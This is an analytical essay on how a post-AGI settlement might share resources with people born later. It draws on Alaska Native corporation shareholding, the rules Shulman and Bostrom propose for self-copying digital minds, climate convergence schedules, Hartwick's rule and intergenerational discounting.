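Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes how the cut-off affected Justin Mitchak Gatten, then 37, in the northern town of Utqiagvik. The village corporation there, Ukpeagvik Iñupiat Corporation, received 340 square miles of land and offered housing lots to its original shareholders. Gatten had 10 shares from his mother but didn't qualify for a lot. He rented an old metal hut outside town for a family of six, with water delivered by truck. Gerad Godfrey, born in 1972, grew up watching three older siblings receive thousands of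 dollars in dividends. When his father asked for help campaigning for a seat on the corporation's board, Godfrey refused, saying it wasn't his corporation.

In *Public Law 100-241* (1988), the US Congress declared that each corporation's shareholders must be allowed to decide whether Natives born after the cut-off should take part. Under *Title 43—Public Lands § 1606*, a regional corporation can amend its articles to issue shares to them and, optionally, to their descendants. *ANCSA*, a summary by the regional corporation Chugach, says corporations may also issue new shares to elders and to people who missed the original enrolment.

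This gave the decision to the people who stood to lose by it. If a corporation has a fixed amount to pay out, more shares mean a smaller dividend on each. At Afognak Native Corporation, 100 shares brought in about $20,000 a year in 2021. If the corporation doubled its number of shareholders by issuing 100 shares to each new one, the dividend on an original shareholder's 100 shares would fall to about $10,000. Younger shareholders might also vote out board members.

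By 2021, 33 years after the amendments, six of the 12 regional corporations based in Alaska had issued new shares, but only about six of the more than 150 village corporations had done so. Sealaska's shareholders split almost evenly in an early advisory vote and approved new shares in 2007. Kuukpik, a village corporation, issued new shares only after six years of discussion. In 2017, UIC's shareholders passed a proposal recommending new shares, but the board was still studying the question four years later.

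Self-interest is only part of the explanation. To arrange a vote, a corporation has to pay lawyers, consultants and actuaries, which some small corporations cannot easily afford. Some older shareholders live in places with few jobs and depend on their dividends. Godfrey, who eventually inherited shares and served on Afognak's board, opposes issuing new ones. He points out that the original shareholders gave up early dividends so the company could invest in the businesses that now pay so well. His argument is fair for wealth that people built by saving, but much weaker for the land, which nobody on the original list created.

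Corporations that opened their lists found ways to soften the effect:

- Sealaska makes descendants wait until they are 18, and gave its elders 100 extra non-voting shares.
- Doyon, a regional corporation, issues 30 shares at birth and 70 more at 18.
- Kuukpik issued 50 shares to each descendant at first and planned to add five a year for ten years.
- Some corporations still require new shareholders to be at least one quarter Alaska Native.

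Extra shares for elders can considerably reduce the loss they take when new shareholders join. Suppose again that a corporation doubles its number of shareholders, but also gives every original shareholder 100 extra shares. The original shareholders' dividends then fall by a third instead of a half. The ancestry requirement is a less attractive compromise because, although it may protect the corporation's Native character, it gradually closes the shareholder list again as people have children with partners from outside the community.

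Shares also gave their owners a say in how the corporation was run. Hallie Bissett inherited only three shares in the regional corporation CIRI, and some of her quarterly dividends were about $20, but owning the shares allowed her to win a seat on its board. People born after a settlement might similarly want a vote on how the common resources are used, even if they had enough to live on.

Alaska gives some reason for hope, since shareholders in several corporations voted to admit people born later, even though this reduced their own dividends. But those people were their children, nieces and nephews, in communities with a strong tradition of holding land together. Owners after AGI might be less generous towards strangers' children or digital minds. They might also live indefinitely, in which case nobody would inherit. The starting rule probably mattered as well. In Alaska, people born later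 were excluded unless a majority voted to let them in. If the law had included them unless a majority voted to keep them out, the cost and delay of holding a vote would have worked in their favour.

### Minds that can copy themselves

Human families grow slowly enough for a settlement to adjust, but digital minds might multiply too quickly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider software minds that matter morally in their own right, such as conscious AI systems or detailed simulations of human brains. Given enough hardware, such a mind could produce an adult copy of itself almost at once, so population growth that takes humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

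Suppose the settlement uses an open list and divides 1,000 shares equally among 100 present people, one of whom is a digital mind who then makes 900 copies. Each of the 1,000 claimants now has 1 share, so the original and the copies hold 901 shares, up from 10, while the other 99 people's total has fallen from 990 to 99. If the copies all want the same things, one person has in effect gained control of about 90% of the resource without buying or stealing any of it.

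Others would have to copy themselves too or lose almost everything. If all 100 people made 900 copies each, each person and their copies would again have 10 shares between them, but each of the 90,100 minds would have only about a hundredth of a share. Humans who could not copy themselves would do worst. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds could quickly fall below what a human needs to survive, yet still be enough for a digital mind, which may be much cheaper to keep alive. Dividing the money according to who would benefit most could be even worse for humans, since the same sum might buy a day of life for a human or a year for a digital mind.

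A settlement could refuse to count digital minds, and a closed list would automatically exclude any created later. Shulman and Bostrom compare such policies to doctrines once used to justify oppression. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If that is right, a digital mind created in year 50 has as good a claim to a share as a human child born that year. Anyone who thinks machines cannot be conscious will reject the comparison, but basing a permanent settlement on that view would be very risky.

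### Counting copies as one claimant

One remedy is to give a person and all their copies one person's allotment to divide. The original and 900 copies would then split 10 shares, or about 0.011 each, and nobody could gain at other people's expense by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might similarly have to share their vote with the copies in elections. They also note that an exact copy may be a second instance of the same person rather than a new person.

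That seems plausible a minute after copying, but less so after a century, when the two may have different friends, memories and opinions. Identical twins begin with the same genes, but nobody thinks they should share one vote. The later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) compares closely related digital minds to the same person at different times, and suggests that they might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. Collective rights would suit copies who still worked together, but would be hard on a copy who had left the group.

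The rule also has a loophole. Someone who wanted more shares could create 900 new minds that were not copies but had the same goals. To close this loophole, the settlement would have to make every new mind draw on its creator's share, however different the two were. That would be a family share again, with a disadvantage that human families mostly avoid. A digital mind may have only one creator, so family lines need not merge, and the descendants of a prolific copier could remain poor however many generations passed.

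Bostrom and Shulman accept that beings with equal moral status may sometimes need different treatment. Their example is limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. Limiting a copy's vote seems easier to justify than limiting its income, because a copy that cannot pay for its hardware may stop running.

### Requiring creators to provide

Shulman and Bostrom also imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some people would have enormous numbers of children they could not support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Society would surely restrict such reproduction, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs. They argue that if such a rule would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds.

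To protect other people, the endowment a creator gives new minds has to replace their claim on the common resources. If the new minds also join the open list, the creator can still gain by making them. If the endowment replaces their claim, a creator with 10 shares who had to give each new mind 1 share could make at most ten.

The size of the endowment matters just as much. If the law required only enough to keep a digital mind running, someone could use the same 10 shares to create thousands of minds, each with barely enough to live on and no further claim on anyone. A large endowment would protect the minds better, but mainly the rich would be able to create them. Under grandfathering, an owner with 82 shares could create 41 times as many minds as someone with 2.

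Creators would also have to pay before the minds existed. If a creator went bankrupt or broke the law, the new minds would still need support, through no fault of their own. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that other people must contribute to supporting human children when parents cannot or will not. If the same rule covered minds that can be made by the million, people would have an incentive to create them first and default afterwards.

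### Limiting creation

The most direct remedy is to limit how many minds anyone may create. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits allocated by quota. If each of the 100 present people could create one new mind every 30 years, and the new minds had to wait 30 years before doing the same, the list could stay open, because everyone would know roughly how fast their share would shrink. Letting people sell their permits would help those who wanted larger families, but the rich could also buy up the right to create minds.

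A limit on copying restricts reproductive freedom, and most people would object strongly to a similar limit on human births. Digital minds can reproduce much faster than humans, which is a good reason for stricter rules on copying. Bostrom and Shulman think that if digital minds qualified for a universal basic income, it would require limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas human population growth would become a problem only in the very long run. But a quota that applied only to digital minds would have to be justified by this difference in speed, so a digital mind that wanted one child a century could reasonably ask for the same freedom as a human.

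Enforcing limits on creating minds would be intrusive, since anyone with a suitable computer could create them in secret. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital inspectors could examine private hardware, report any crimes and erase their own memories of everything else. That might protect privacy on Earth, but distant star systems would need permanent inspectors, much like the nightwatchman Forethought describes. Even then, the safest system would probably combine limits with endowments, because a mind created illegally would still need something to live on.

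Shulman and Bostrom's broader proposal is to divide resources between groups before counting individuals. If humans received 0.01 percent of a vastly larger total and digital minds received the rest, humans could still be far richer than they are today, however many copies anyone made. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* suggests one possible minimum of a quadrillionth of all the resources within reach for each person. Ten billion people would together receive a thousandth of one percent. A settlement could guarantee that much to everyone on a closed list of people alive at the transition and still have almost everything left for people born later.

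## Convergence schedules: from existing holdings to equal shares

A convergence schedule gradually moves everyone from their existing holdings to an equal share by a set date. It falls between grandfathering, which lets owners keep their lead permanently, and an immediate switch to equal shares. The best-known version is Contraction and Convergence, from climate policy.

### Contraction and Convergence

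Aubrey Meyer founded the Global Commons Institute in 1990 to campaign for a plan with two parts, contraction and convergence. Under contraction, the world's total emissions shrink until greenhouse gases level off at a concentration that governments consider safe. Under convergence, each country's allowance moves from its current emissions to the same amount per person everywhere. Meyer (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, explains that governments would negotiate the two rates, revise them as the science improved, and let countries trade their allowances. At the Kyoto conference in 1997, African countries asked for the text on emissions trading to mention the plan. The American delegate replied that it might belong in a later agreement.

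The plan's most important supporter in Britain was the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an expert body that advised the government. In 2000 the commission concluded that a lasting climate treaty would eventually have to give countries equal allowances per person. But immediate compliance would force rich countries to make drastic cuts that would seriously damage their economies. The commission therefore wanted allowances to converge over several decades, so that "'grandfather rights' would gradually be removed". After that, all countries' allowances would fall at the same rate. The commission also warned that trading would achieve little if rich countries bought up poor countries' allowances cheaply.

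The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution calculated that if convergence finished in 2050 and carbon dioxide levelled off at 550 parts per million, Britain would have to cut its emissions by almost 60 percent by 2050 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Its press release, *Royal Commission calls for transformation in the UK's use of energy* (2000), led with the 60 percent cut. The government adopted that target in 2003 but never committed to the convergence rule used to derive it.

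The change would have been larger for other countries. *Burden-sharing Rules for Stabilizing Greenhouse-gas Concentrations and Their Equity Implications* (Miketa and Schrattenholzer, 2004) used the same concentration and convergence date. The United States' allowance in 2050 would have been 72 percent below its 1990 emissions, and India's would have been more than ten times its 1990 emissions.

### A sixty-year schedule

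The simplest schedule follows a straight line. If T is the convergence date, a person's share at time t is

(1 − t/T) × starting share + (t/T) × equal share

The equal share is the total divided by the number of people on the list that year. At the start only existing holdings count, and at T only the equal share does.

The table applies this to the example of 1,000 shares, with T set at 60 years and an open list. People born later have a starting share of zero.

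| Shares per person | Start | Just before year 30 | Year 30 | Just before year 60 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 82 | 46 | 43.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Other present person | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Person born in year 30 | – | – | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Person born in year 60 | – | – | – | – | 2.5 |

The owners lose their advantage by year 60, but by then each has received 2,647.5 units, compared with 450 if everyone had shared equally from the start. A person born in year 30 receives 112.5 units by year 60, compared with 150 under equal sharing. A person born in year 60 gets a full equal share from birth, so the schedule doesn't reduce their income.

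Compared with immediate equality, the ten owners together gain 21,975 units. Of this gain, 18,225 units (83 percent) come from the 90 other people alive now, and the rest come from the 100 people born in year 30. For people born later, the choice of list therefore matters more than the speed of convergence. With a closed list, everyone born after it closes would have no share, however short the schedule.

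### Who gains from the date and the path

The convergence date decides how much the owners keep. The next table shows what each person would receive by year 60 under different dates.

| Convergence date | Owner | Other present person | Person born in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal from the start | 450 | 450 | 150 |
| Year 30 | 1,530 | 330 | 150 |
| Year 60 | 2,647.5 | 247.5 | 112.5 |
| Year 120 | 3,783.75 | 183.75 | 56.25 |
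| Never | 4,920 | 120 | 0 |

Countries negotiating over emissions have a similar conflict of interest. Bode (2003) points out in *Equal Emissions per Capita over Time* that a late convergence date leaves developing countries with fewer permits in total. No date is obviously correct, and the parties with the largest holdings will usually argue for a later one.

Two schedules with the same final date can also differ greatly in between, so a settlement that fixed only the date would leave a lot to argue about. Miketa and Schrattenholzer adapted a formula from the Global Commons Institute in which allowances close a growing fraction of the remaining gap at each step. Applied every year in the example, it would leave each owner with roughly 20 shares by year 15, compared with 64 under the straight-line schedule.

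When the population is growing, straight-line schedules can leave some income unassigned. Suppose each person's holding moved in a straight line from their starting share to the 2.5 shares they should have in year 60. In year 30 an owner would have 42.25 shares, another present person 2.25 and a newborn 1.25. Everyone's holdings would total only 750 of the 1,000 shares, so a quarter of the income would belong to nobody. Miketa and Schrattenholzer chose their formula partly because it always allocates the whole total. The formula used here does too, because it recalculates the equal share whenever the population changes.

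### Grandfathering with an end date

A United Nations survey reprinted in the Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence* describes the plan as combining equal rights with grandfathering. Critics can reasonably ask why a rule that is unfair as a permanent arrangement should be acceptable for 60 years.

The usual argument for moving to equal shares gradually is that people need time to adjust. Arler (2020), in *The global community and distributions of rights and responsibilities*, suggests using grandfathering during a "fair warning period" and reducing its influence over time. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, similarly cut each country's use in steps from its existing level.

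In *Curbing Climate Change?*, Baer and Athanasiou (2007) critique a climate plan from the Swedish power company Vattenfall. They accept that a gradual start can protect economies from a sudden shock, but insist that this protection must be "finite and reasonable" and must give way when it conflicts with protecting the poor.

In the example, a 60-year schedule is finite but hard to call reasonable. Large owners do not need that long to adjust, and someone with 2 shares would have to wait 15 years to reach 4. A settlement could protect people with modest savings and workers who lose their wages without protecting everyone else's holdings for as long.

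A schedule reduces the incentive to grab resources before the settlement starts. Under grandfathering, an extra share brings in one unit a year forever, whereas under the 60-year schedule its yield falls steadily from one unit a year to zero, for a total of 30 units. That could still set off a scramble, particularly if people expected to invest the early income at a high return.

### Counting what people have already received

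Contraction and Convergence equalises what people may emit from a certain date onwards. It does not adjust for how much they emitted before that date, or for how much more the rich emit during the transition.

Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the UN's climate science panel, suggested that faster convergence could make up for past emissions, according to the Global Commons Institute. Faster convergence would help poor countries, but even immediate convergence would only stop the gap in total emissions per person from growing.

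Bode proposes instead that every country have the same total emissions per person from 1992, when governments agreed the UN climate convention, to 2092. A country that emits more than average early on must therefore emit less than average later, and its allowance can fall below zero. It would then have to buy permits from other countries to cover all its emissions and its debt.

Bode tested this with forecasts made in 2003. Germany's allowance would become negative around 2040. If the United States joined in 2022, by the mid-2060s it would owe almost as much each year as it had been expected to emit around 2020. India's allowance would peak at about four times its expected 2020 emissions. High emitters would not gain by waiting to join, because whatever they emitted in the meantime would be subtracted from their later allowances. Under an ordinary convergence schedule, they would keep what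 they gained from each year of delay.

Suppose a settlement after AGI left all holdings untouched for 30 years and then applied Bode's rule. By then, each owner would have received 2,460 units, although an equal share for the full 60 years is 450. To make the totals equal by year 60, each owner would have to give back 67 units a year for the next 30 years. Each of the other present people would receive 13 units a year, and each person born in year 30 would receive 5.

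Bode concedes that negative allowances may be politically unacceptable. They would also be unfair to people who had spent the money and could not repay it. But after AGI the largest owners would probably have invested most of their money, so they could repay it more easily than a country could take back its emissions.

A convergence schedule also has to set how far back to count. Many descendants of early emitters gained little from those emissions, and Arler thinks negotiators can ignore emissions before the 1980s without serious injustice, because most excess emissions are recent. A settlement after AGI could count what each person has received since the settlement began and leave anything earlier to other rules.

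In 1990, the Japanese researcher Yasumasa Fujii went much further. According to Miketa and Schrattenholzer, he divided emissions equally among everyone born between 1800 and 2100, which came to 1.37 tonnes of carbon per person per year. This is one of the few climate proposals that give people not yet born the same claim as the living. It requires a population forecast and an end date, and people born after that date get no share.

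### Poor countries that must cut before they have developed

Under Contraction and Convergence, a country that starts below the world average may increase its emissions for a while. But if the global total shrinks quickly, the country soon has to start cutting, perhaps while most of its people are still poor.

*Sharing the effort under a global carbon budget* (Höhne and Moltmann 2009) calculated this for a world that cut emissions to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. The poorest countries would have had slightly more than they needed until 2020 and would have faced cuts from about 2025. In 2050, China's emissions would have had to be over 70 percent below their 1990 level, and India's slightly below theirs.

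They also tested a variant called Common but Differentiated Convergence, which Höhne helped to develop. Rich countries start converging at once. A poor country has no binding limit until its emissions per person reach a threshold below the world average, which falls every year. In their calculations, they set the threshold 22 to 35 percent below that average. This gives poor countries more time and makes some allowance for rich countries' past emissions. It also removes the surplus permits that the poorest countries would receive under the original plan, so they lose a source of income in return for the delay.

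The delay would have made little difference by 2050. The poorest countries' cuts would have started after 2030 instead of 2025, and China and India would have faced much the same limits in 2050 as under the original plan. Only about half a tonne per person would have been available in 2050, so any rule that ended in equal shares would have been hard on both countries. A rule based on each country's wealth and past emissions would have let India more than triple its 1990 emissions by 2050. Under that rule, rich countries would have had to cut emissions by 157 percent, which means eliminating their own and paying for large reductions abroad.

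In 2025, Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* that many estimates of countries' fair shares still start from current emissions, which rewards countries that have delayed cutting them. If fair shares apply immediately, rich countries with high emissions fall much further short and have to pay for cuts elsewhere to make up the difference.

A schedule that limits how fast rich countries must cut can leave poorer ones with steeper cuts. The Vattenfall plan allocated emissions permits largely according to the size of each economy and capped how fast rich countries' allowances could fall. Baer and Athanasiou found that India's allowance would fall steeply from 2025, when Indians would still emit only about a quarter as much per person as Americans, while the American allowance would continue to decline slowly.

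A similar cap after AGI would limit owners' losses by leaving less for people born later. If no owner could lose more than one share a year, each owner would still have 22 shares in year 60, and the other 390 people would have 2 each instead of 2.5.

A settlement could also do the opposite and exempt people born later from the phase-in. In year 30, each newborn would get the full equal share of 5 instead of 2.5. If the extra shares came only from the owners, each owner would have 18.5 shares instead of 43.5, still nearly four times an equal share. It is hard to see how the owners could object, since a newborn has no old way of life to adjust and has done nothing to deserve a late start.

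### Three ways to fade ownership

Governments can reduce emissions allowances by issuing fewer permits each year. Ownership of land, companies or stars does not normally shrink this way, so a settlement would have to build the decline into the tax system or the titles.

A rising tax can reproduce the straight-line formula exactly. The tax on income from the resource starts at zero, rises by one sixtieth of that income each year, and funds an equal dividend for everyone. In year 30 the rate is 50 percent, so an owner keeps 41 of the 82 units and receives a dividend of 2.5, for a total of 43.5.

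This tax would suit land and starlight better than machines, because nobody would replace a worn-out factory if the government was about to take all its income. Owners would also still decide how to use all their original holdings in year 59, even though they would keep less than 2 percent of the income.

**Expiring leases.** People could hold stars or land for a limited period, after which the resource would pass to a common fund. Singapore already sells most of its public flats on 99-year leases, and patents usually expire after 20 years. An owner with 60-year leases on all 82 shares would receive 4,920 units before losing everything at once, while the convergence schedule gives the same owner little more than half of that. To follow the schedule more closely, a sixtieth of each owner's leases would have to expire every year.

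Leaseholders also have little reason to look after something they are about to lose. A settlement could pay them for improvements when a lease ends, if someone could value the improvements fairly. Fair valuation seems manageable for a solar farm but much harder for a society that has grown up around a star.

**New shares.** A company can reduce its owners' stakes by issuing new shares to a fund that belongs to everyone. In the mid-1970s the Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits each year to funds run by the unions. A company with annual profits of 10 percent of its value would issue 2 percent more shares a year, and the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Sweden introduced a much weaker version in the 1980s and abolished it in the early 1990s.

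Unlike a tax, issuing new shares transfers votes as well as income. But if a company issues a constant percentage each year, the original owners never quite lose their advantage. At 2 percent a year, they would still own about 30 percent of the company after 60 years. To follow the straight-line schedule, a company that starts with 1,000 shares would need 2,000 in total by year 30 and 60,000 by year 59. No number of new shares could reduce the original owners' stake to zero in year 60, so at some point it would be simpler to cancel the old shares.

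Leases or taxes would work better for land and stars, and new shares would work better for companies. Issuing too many shares, however, would discourage investment much as a high tax does. Using several methods together would make it harder for owners to avoid the schedule by moving their wealth between kinds of assets.

### When the economy doubles every year

Sixty years is a long time in an economy that doubles every year, because the same growth would take about 1,400 years at today's rate of roughly 3 percent.

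The effect of growth on a schedule depends on whether the schedule covers new wealth. If it covers everything, including whatever owners buy with their profits, almost all the income of the 60 years arrives in the last few, when shares are nearly equal. Over the whole period, each owner then receives about 1.37 times an equal share, compared with nearly six times when income stays constant.

Suppose instead that the schedule covers only the original 1,000 shares, and owners can invest the income in new machines that double in value every year. Early income then matters most, so by year 60 an owner would have about 98 percent of what they would have had if they had kept the original shares permanently, and the schedule would achieve almost nothing. One unit invested at the start would have grown to about a billion units by year 30, when the first group of later people would receive their first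 2.5 units. A settlement that exempted new investment to encourage growth would therefore have to tax large fortunes in some other way.

Rapid growth also removes most of the reason for a long schedule. The Royal Commission wanted convergence to take decades because rich countries would have to cut what they used. If income doubled every year, an owner could go from 82 shares to 10 in four years and still end up with almost twice as much income as at the start, because each share would yield 16 times as much. A settlement could therefore finish convergence once the economy had grown by a certain factor, rather than on a fixed date. That would protect owners from sudden losses if growth was slow and stop them from benefiting from larger shares for decades if it was fast.

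Land would not grow in this way, and energy could not do so for long. An economy that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth could double only about 31 more times before it needed the Sun's whole output. A 60-year schedule could be only about half finished by then. Whoever had built the most solar collectors might then hold most of an energy supply that no longer grew.

### Resources that run out, or that somebody takes first

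A convergence schedule assumes that some of the resource will be left on the convergence date. Under the emissions budget that Höhne and Moltmann used, countries would have used up the whole budget by the time they had equal shares. The world could emit a net 870 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases from 2009 to 2100, but it would emit 880 billion tonnes between 2010 and 2050. In later decades, forests would have to absorb more than people emitted to bring the total back down.

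The same could happen with any store of fuel or raw material. Suppose there were 60,000 units of fuel instead of 1,000 permanent shares, and people used 1,000 units a year according to the schedule. The ten owners would use 26,475 units between them. In year 60, when everyone's share became equal, no fuel would be left, and the 200 people born that year would get nothing. Fujii's rule would divide the fuel itself among all 400 people, giving each 150 units.

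A fading title could make the problem worse. Owners who can decide how quickly to use a resource have a strong reason to use it before their share shrinks, just as someone whose lease on a forest is ending has a reason to cut down the trees. A schedule for fuel would need to limit how much anyone could use each year, as well as specify who could use it. Setting each person's total in advance, as Fujii did, is safer for resources that run out.

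Space is a different problem, because stars last but owners may be able to put them out of reach. An owner who launched probes at nearly the speed of light in year 5 could have some of them almost 55 light years away by year 60. Nobody could catch up with them to enforce the equal shares due by then, although an AI like Forethought's nightwatchman could travel with them and enforce the shares on arrival. Even on Earth, owners who held most of the world's wealth for decades might gain enough power to cancel the last part of the schedule.

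A long convergence schedule suits houses, farms and companies much better than it suits space. Owners of existing property may need time to adjust, and a later government can usually tax or reclaim what they have. Nobody depends on a distant star yet, so there is nothing to phase out, and an agreement could require equal shares before the first probe leaves.

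## How much to leave for people born later

Equal sharing is hardest when using a resource destroys it. Suppose there are 1,000 units of fuel that nobody can replace, and each generation has 100 people. Ten generations could have 1 unit per person, but a thousand could have only 0.01. If the generations never end, any equal share above zero would eventually use up the fuel.

Each generation could instead burn a tenth of the fuel it inherited. Some fuel would always remain, but people in the first generation would get 1 unit each, people in the tenth 0.39, and people in the hundredth about 0.00003. Unless people can find a substitute for the fuel, any rule for dividing it has to favour early generations or limit how many generations count.

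### Replacing fuel with machines

In 1974 the economist Robert Solow asked how to make the worst-off generation as well off as possible, a test Rawls had applied to inequality among people alive at the same time. Under this test, every generation should normally consume the same amount. If one consumed less than the rest, it could invest less, or earlier generations could invest more on its behalf. Solow showed that people can burn fuel without making later generations poorer, as long as they build enough machines to make up for it.

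Hartwick (1976) worked out how much is enough. Under Hartwick's rule, people invest everything the fuel earns, after the cost of extracting it, and live on the rest of their income. The total value of fuel and machines then stays constant. In the standard model, output Y depends on the stock of machines K and the fuel burned each year F:

Y = K^a × F^b

The owners of machines receive a fraction a of all income, the owners of fuel receive a fraction b, and the number of workers never changes. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.2, and 100 units of machines help to produce 10 units of output a year. People following Hartwick's rule invest the 2 units that the fuel owners receive and consume the other 8. After 50 years they have twice as many machines and can produce the same output with a quarter of the fuel, and after 100 years they need only a ninth. Over all time, they burn no more fuel than they would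 have burned in 50 years at the original rate, so a stock of that size lasts forever.

This works only if machines earn a larger share of income than fuel, as Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002) explain in *The Hartwick Rule*. If both earned 20 percent, doubling the machines would only halve the fuel needed, and total fuel use would grow without limit. AGI would probably help at first, because owners of capital would receive most income. But Trammell expects natural resources to earn nearly all income eventually. If much of that income went to resources that run out, adding machines could no longer make up for using those resources.

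Population growth makes the rule more demanding. Consumption per person stays constant if machines become more productive at the same rate as the population grows, as Hartwick showed in *Population Growth, Technical Progress, Intergenerational Equity and the Investment of Resource Rents* (1977). In the example of 1,000 shares, the population quadruples in 60 years, so machine productivity would have to grow by about 2.3 percent a year, which seems modest after AGI.

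Wear is a more serious problem because, as Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) point out, the steady decay of machines can undermine the whole result. If 5 percent of the machines wore out each year, people would at first have to use 5 units for replacements and invest another 2, which would leave 3 to consume. Replacements would take more units as the number of machines grew, and by year 30 nothing would be left to consume.

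People can also follow the rule for decades while consuming more than they can sustain. If the fuel had been enough for only 30 years at the original rate, they could still have consumed 8 units a year for 75 years before it suddenly ran out. Asheim and colleagues describe a case like this, and another in which markets work efficiently but fuel is cheap because a later generation will exhaust everything and nobody afterwards will buy any. Fuel might be cheap after AGI for a related reason. If people born later owned almost nothing, they could never pay much for fuel, so its price would not reflect how badly they needed it.

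The rule cannot help if nothing can replace the resource. In the example, people would eventually run the whole economy on a hundredth of the original fuel, then on a ten-thousandth. But real machines and minds always need some energy. Suppose a year of life takes at least 0.01 units of fuel, however good the technology. Then 1,000 units can support at most 100,000 years of life, whether a few people live for a long time or many people live briefly. The same limit would apply to the stars in the very long run, because their fuel is finite too.

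Even where Hartwick's rule works, it preserves only total wealth, so a few families could own all the new machines. The rule also sets a low standard for an economy that could double every year, since people alive now could consume all the potential growth and still leave later generations no poorer than they are.

### Adding up the benefits

Land and starlight yield something every year, so a settlement can divide lasting shares of them. One way to decide how many shares to leave for people born later is to choose the division that does the most good in total. Economists often assume that benefit grows with the logarithm of a person's resources, which means doubling someone's resources does them the same amount of good whether they start with 1 share or 100.

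Let P be the number of present people, L the number of later people and R the number of shares. Each present person gets x and each later person gets y. If a later person's benefit has weight w compared with a present person's, the aim is to maximise

P × ln(x) + w × L × ln(y), where P × x + L × y = R

A little more for someone who already has x adds benefit at the rate 1/x. At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other cannot raise the total, so 1/x must equal w/y. It follows that y = w × x, and therefore

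x = R / (P + w × L) and y = w × R / (P + w × L)

The example has 100 present people and 300 later ones. If everyone takes part in a single division, equal weight gives each person 2.5 shares. If later people's benefits count half as much, each present person gets 4 shares and each later person gets 2. The last column of the table shows the results for 10,000 later people per present person.

| Weight of a later person | Shares per present person, 300 later people | Shares per later person, 300 later people | Part of the total for all present people, 1,000,000 later people |
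|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.01% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 1/10 | 7.7 | 0.77 | 0.1% |
| 1/100 | 9.7 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 1/10,000 | almost 10 | 0.001 | 50% |

Growth makes little difference to what present people should take. If the resources they left doubled in value before later people were born, equal weight would still give present people 2.5 shares each, and later people would get the equivalent of 5 each. Growth increases what later people receive from each unit left to them, but it also makes them richer, so each extra unit does them less good. If benefit is logarithmic, these two effects cancel exactly.

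### Discounting

Pure time discounting reduces the weight of people's wellbeing by a fixed percentage for each year between them and the present. At 1 percent a year, a person born in year 30 has a weight of 0.74 and a person born in year 60 has a weight of 0.55. In the example, a present person would get 3.5 shares, the person born in year 30 would get 2.6, and the person born in year 60 would get 1.9.

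The usual argument for discounting future benefits is that present people would otherwise have to give up too much. Mogensen describes a simple model in which benefit rises with the logarithm of consumption, savings earn 4 percent a year and humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year. If the risk of extinction is the only reason to discount, each generation should save about 97.5 percent of its output.

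Economists can reduce this figure without discounting anyone by assuming that extra resources lose value faster as people get richer. A moderate change of this kind brings the saving rate down to about half. But the same assumption would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. In Mogensen's calculation, someone living on $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to prevent a person living on $360 from losing 1 percent.

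Discounting also has absurd results over long periods. At 1 percent a year, reducing one living person's risk of death by one in a million is worth about as much as saving 4 × 10^15 people 5,000 years from now. Most philosophers reject discounting, according to Schmidt and Barrett (2023) in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. It is hard to see why someone's date of birth should make their suffering matter less, any more than their place of birth should. People may reasonably care more about their own children, but a stranger alive today is no closer to them than a stranger born in year 60.

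A better reason for giving later people less weight is that they might never exist. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 94 percent chance of lasting 60 years but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000. This would hardly affect the example, where people would get between 2.4 and 2.6 shares each, but it could matter a great deal over longer periods. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the danger of extinction is high enough that people should mainly consider the next few thousand years. In a survey of 200 experts on discounting that Mogensen cites, 38 percent favoured a rate of 0.1 percent or less, which is enough to account for a small risk of extinction but little else.

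### When later people vastly outnumber the living

Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate that 10^14 people can be expected to live in the future if humanity stays on Earth, about 10,000 for every person alive today. If people settle other stars or create digital minds, the estimates range from 10^18 to 10^45. If everyone's claim had equal weight, people alive now would get about 0.01 percent of the resources under the lowest estimate and almost nothing under the highest.

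A moderate discount would make little difference. For present people to keep half the resources, each later person would have to count only P/L as much as a present person, which is 1 in 10,000 for the smallest estimate and about 1 in 10^35 for the largest. Mogensen shows how strange such weights are when applied to duties between people alive now. If people were allowed to value their own lives at more than 10^20 times a stranger's, they would be allowed to refuse a risk far smaller than that of driving to the supermarket, even if taking it would certainly save billions of lives.

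However, the calculation exaggerates the conflict over durable resources. If people live for 80 years, a million of them can use the same star one after another, each with its full output for a lifetime. They have to divide the output only with people alive at the same time. A single division among everyone who will ever live makes sense for fuel, or for people who never die and never give anything up. A settlement that let people who do not age own resources permanently would create much of the conflict.

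Derek Parfit thought it more reasonable to limit the sacrifices present people must make than to pretend that later people hardly matter. How strict that limit needs to be depends on what present people would lose.

### Whether present people would miss the rest

Digital minds might get far more wellbeing than humans from each unit of resources. Shulman and Bostrom propose a division that gives humans 0.01 percent of resources and digital minds the rest. Measured by total wellbeing, this would still be about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might also find it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything. Most digital minds would presumably come into existence after a settlement, so the same argument could apply to people born later in general.

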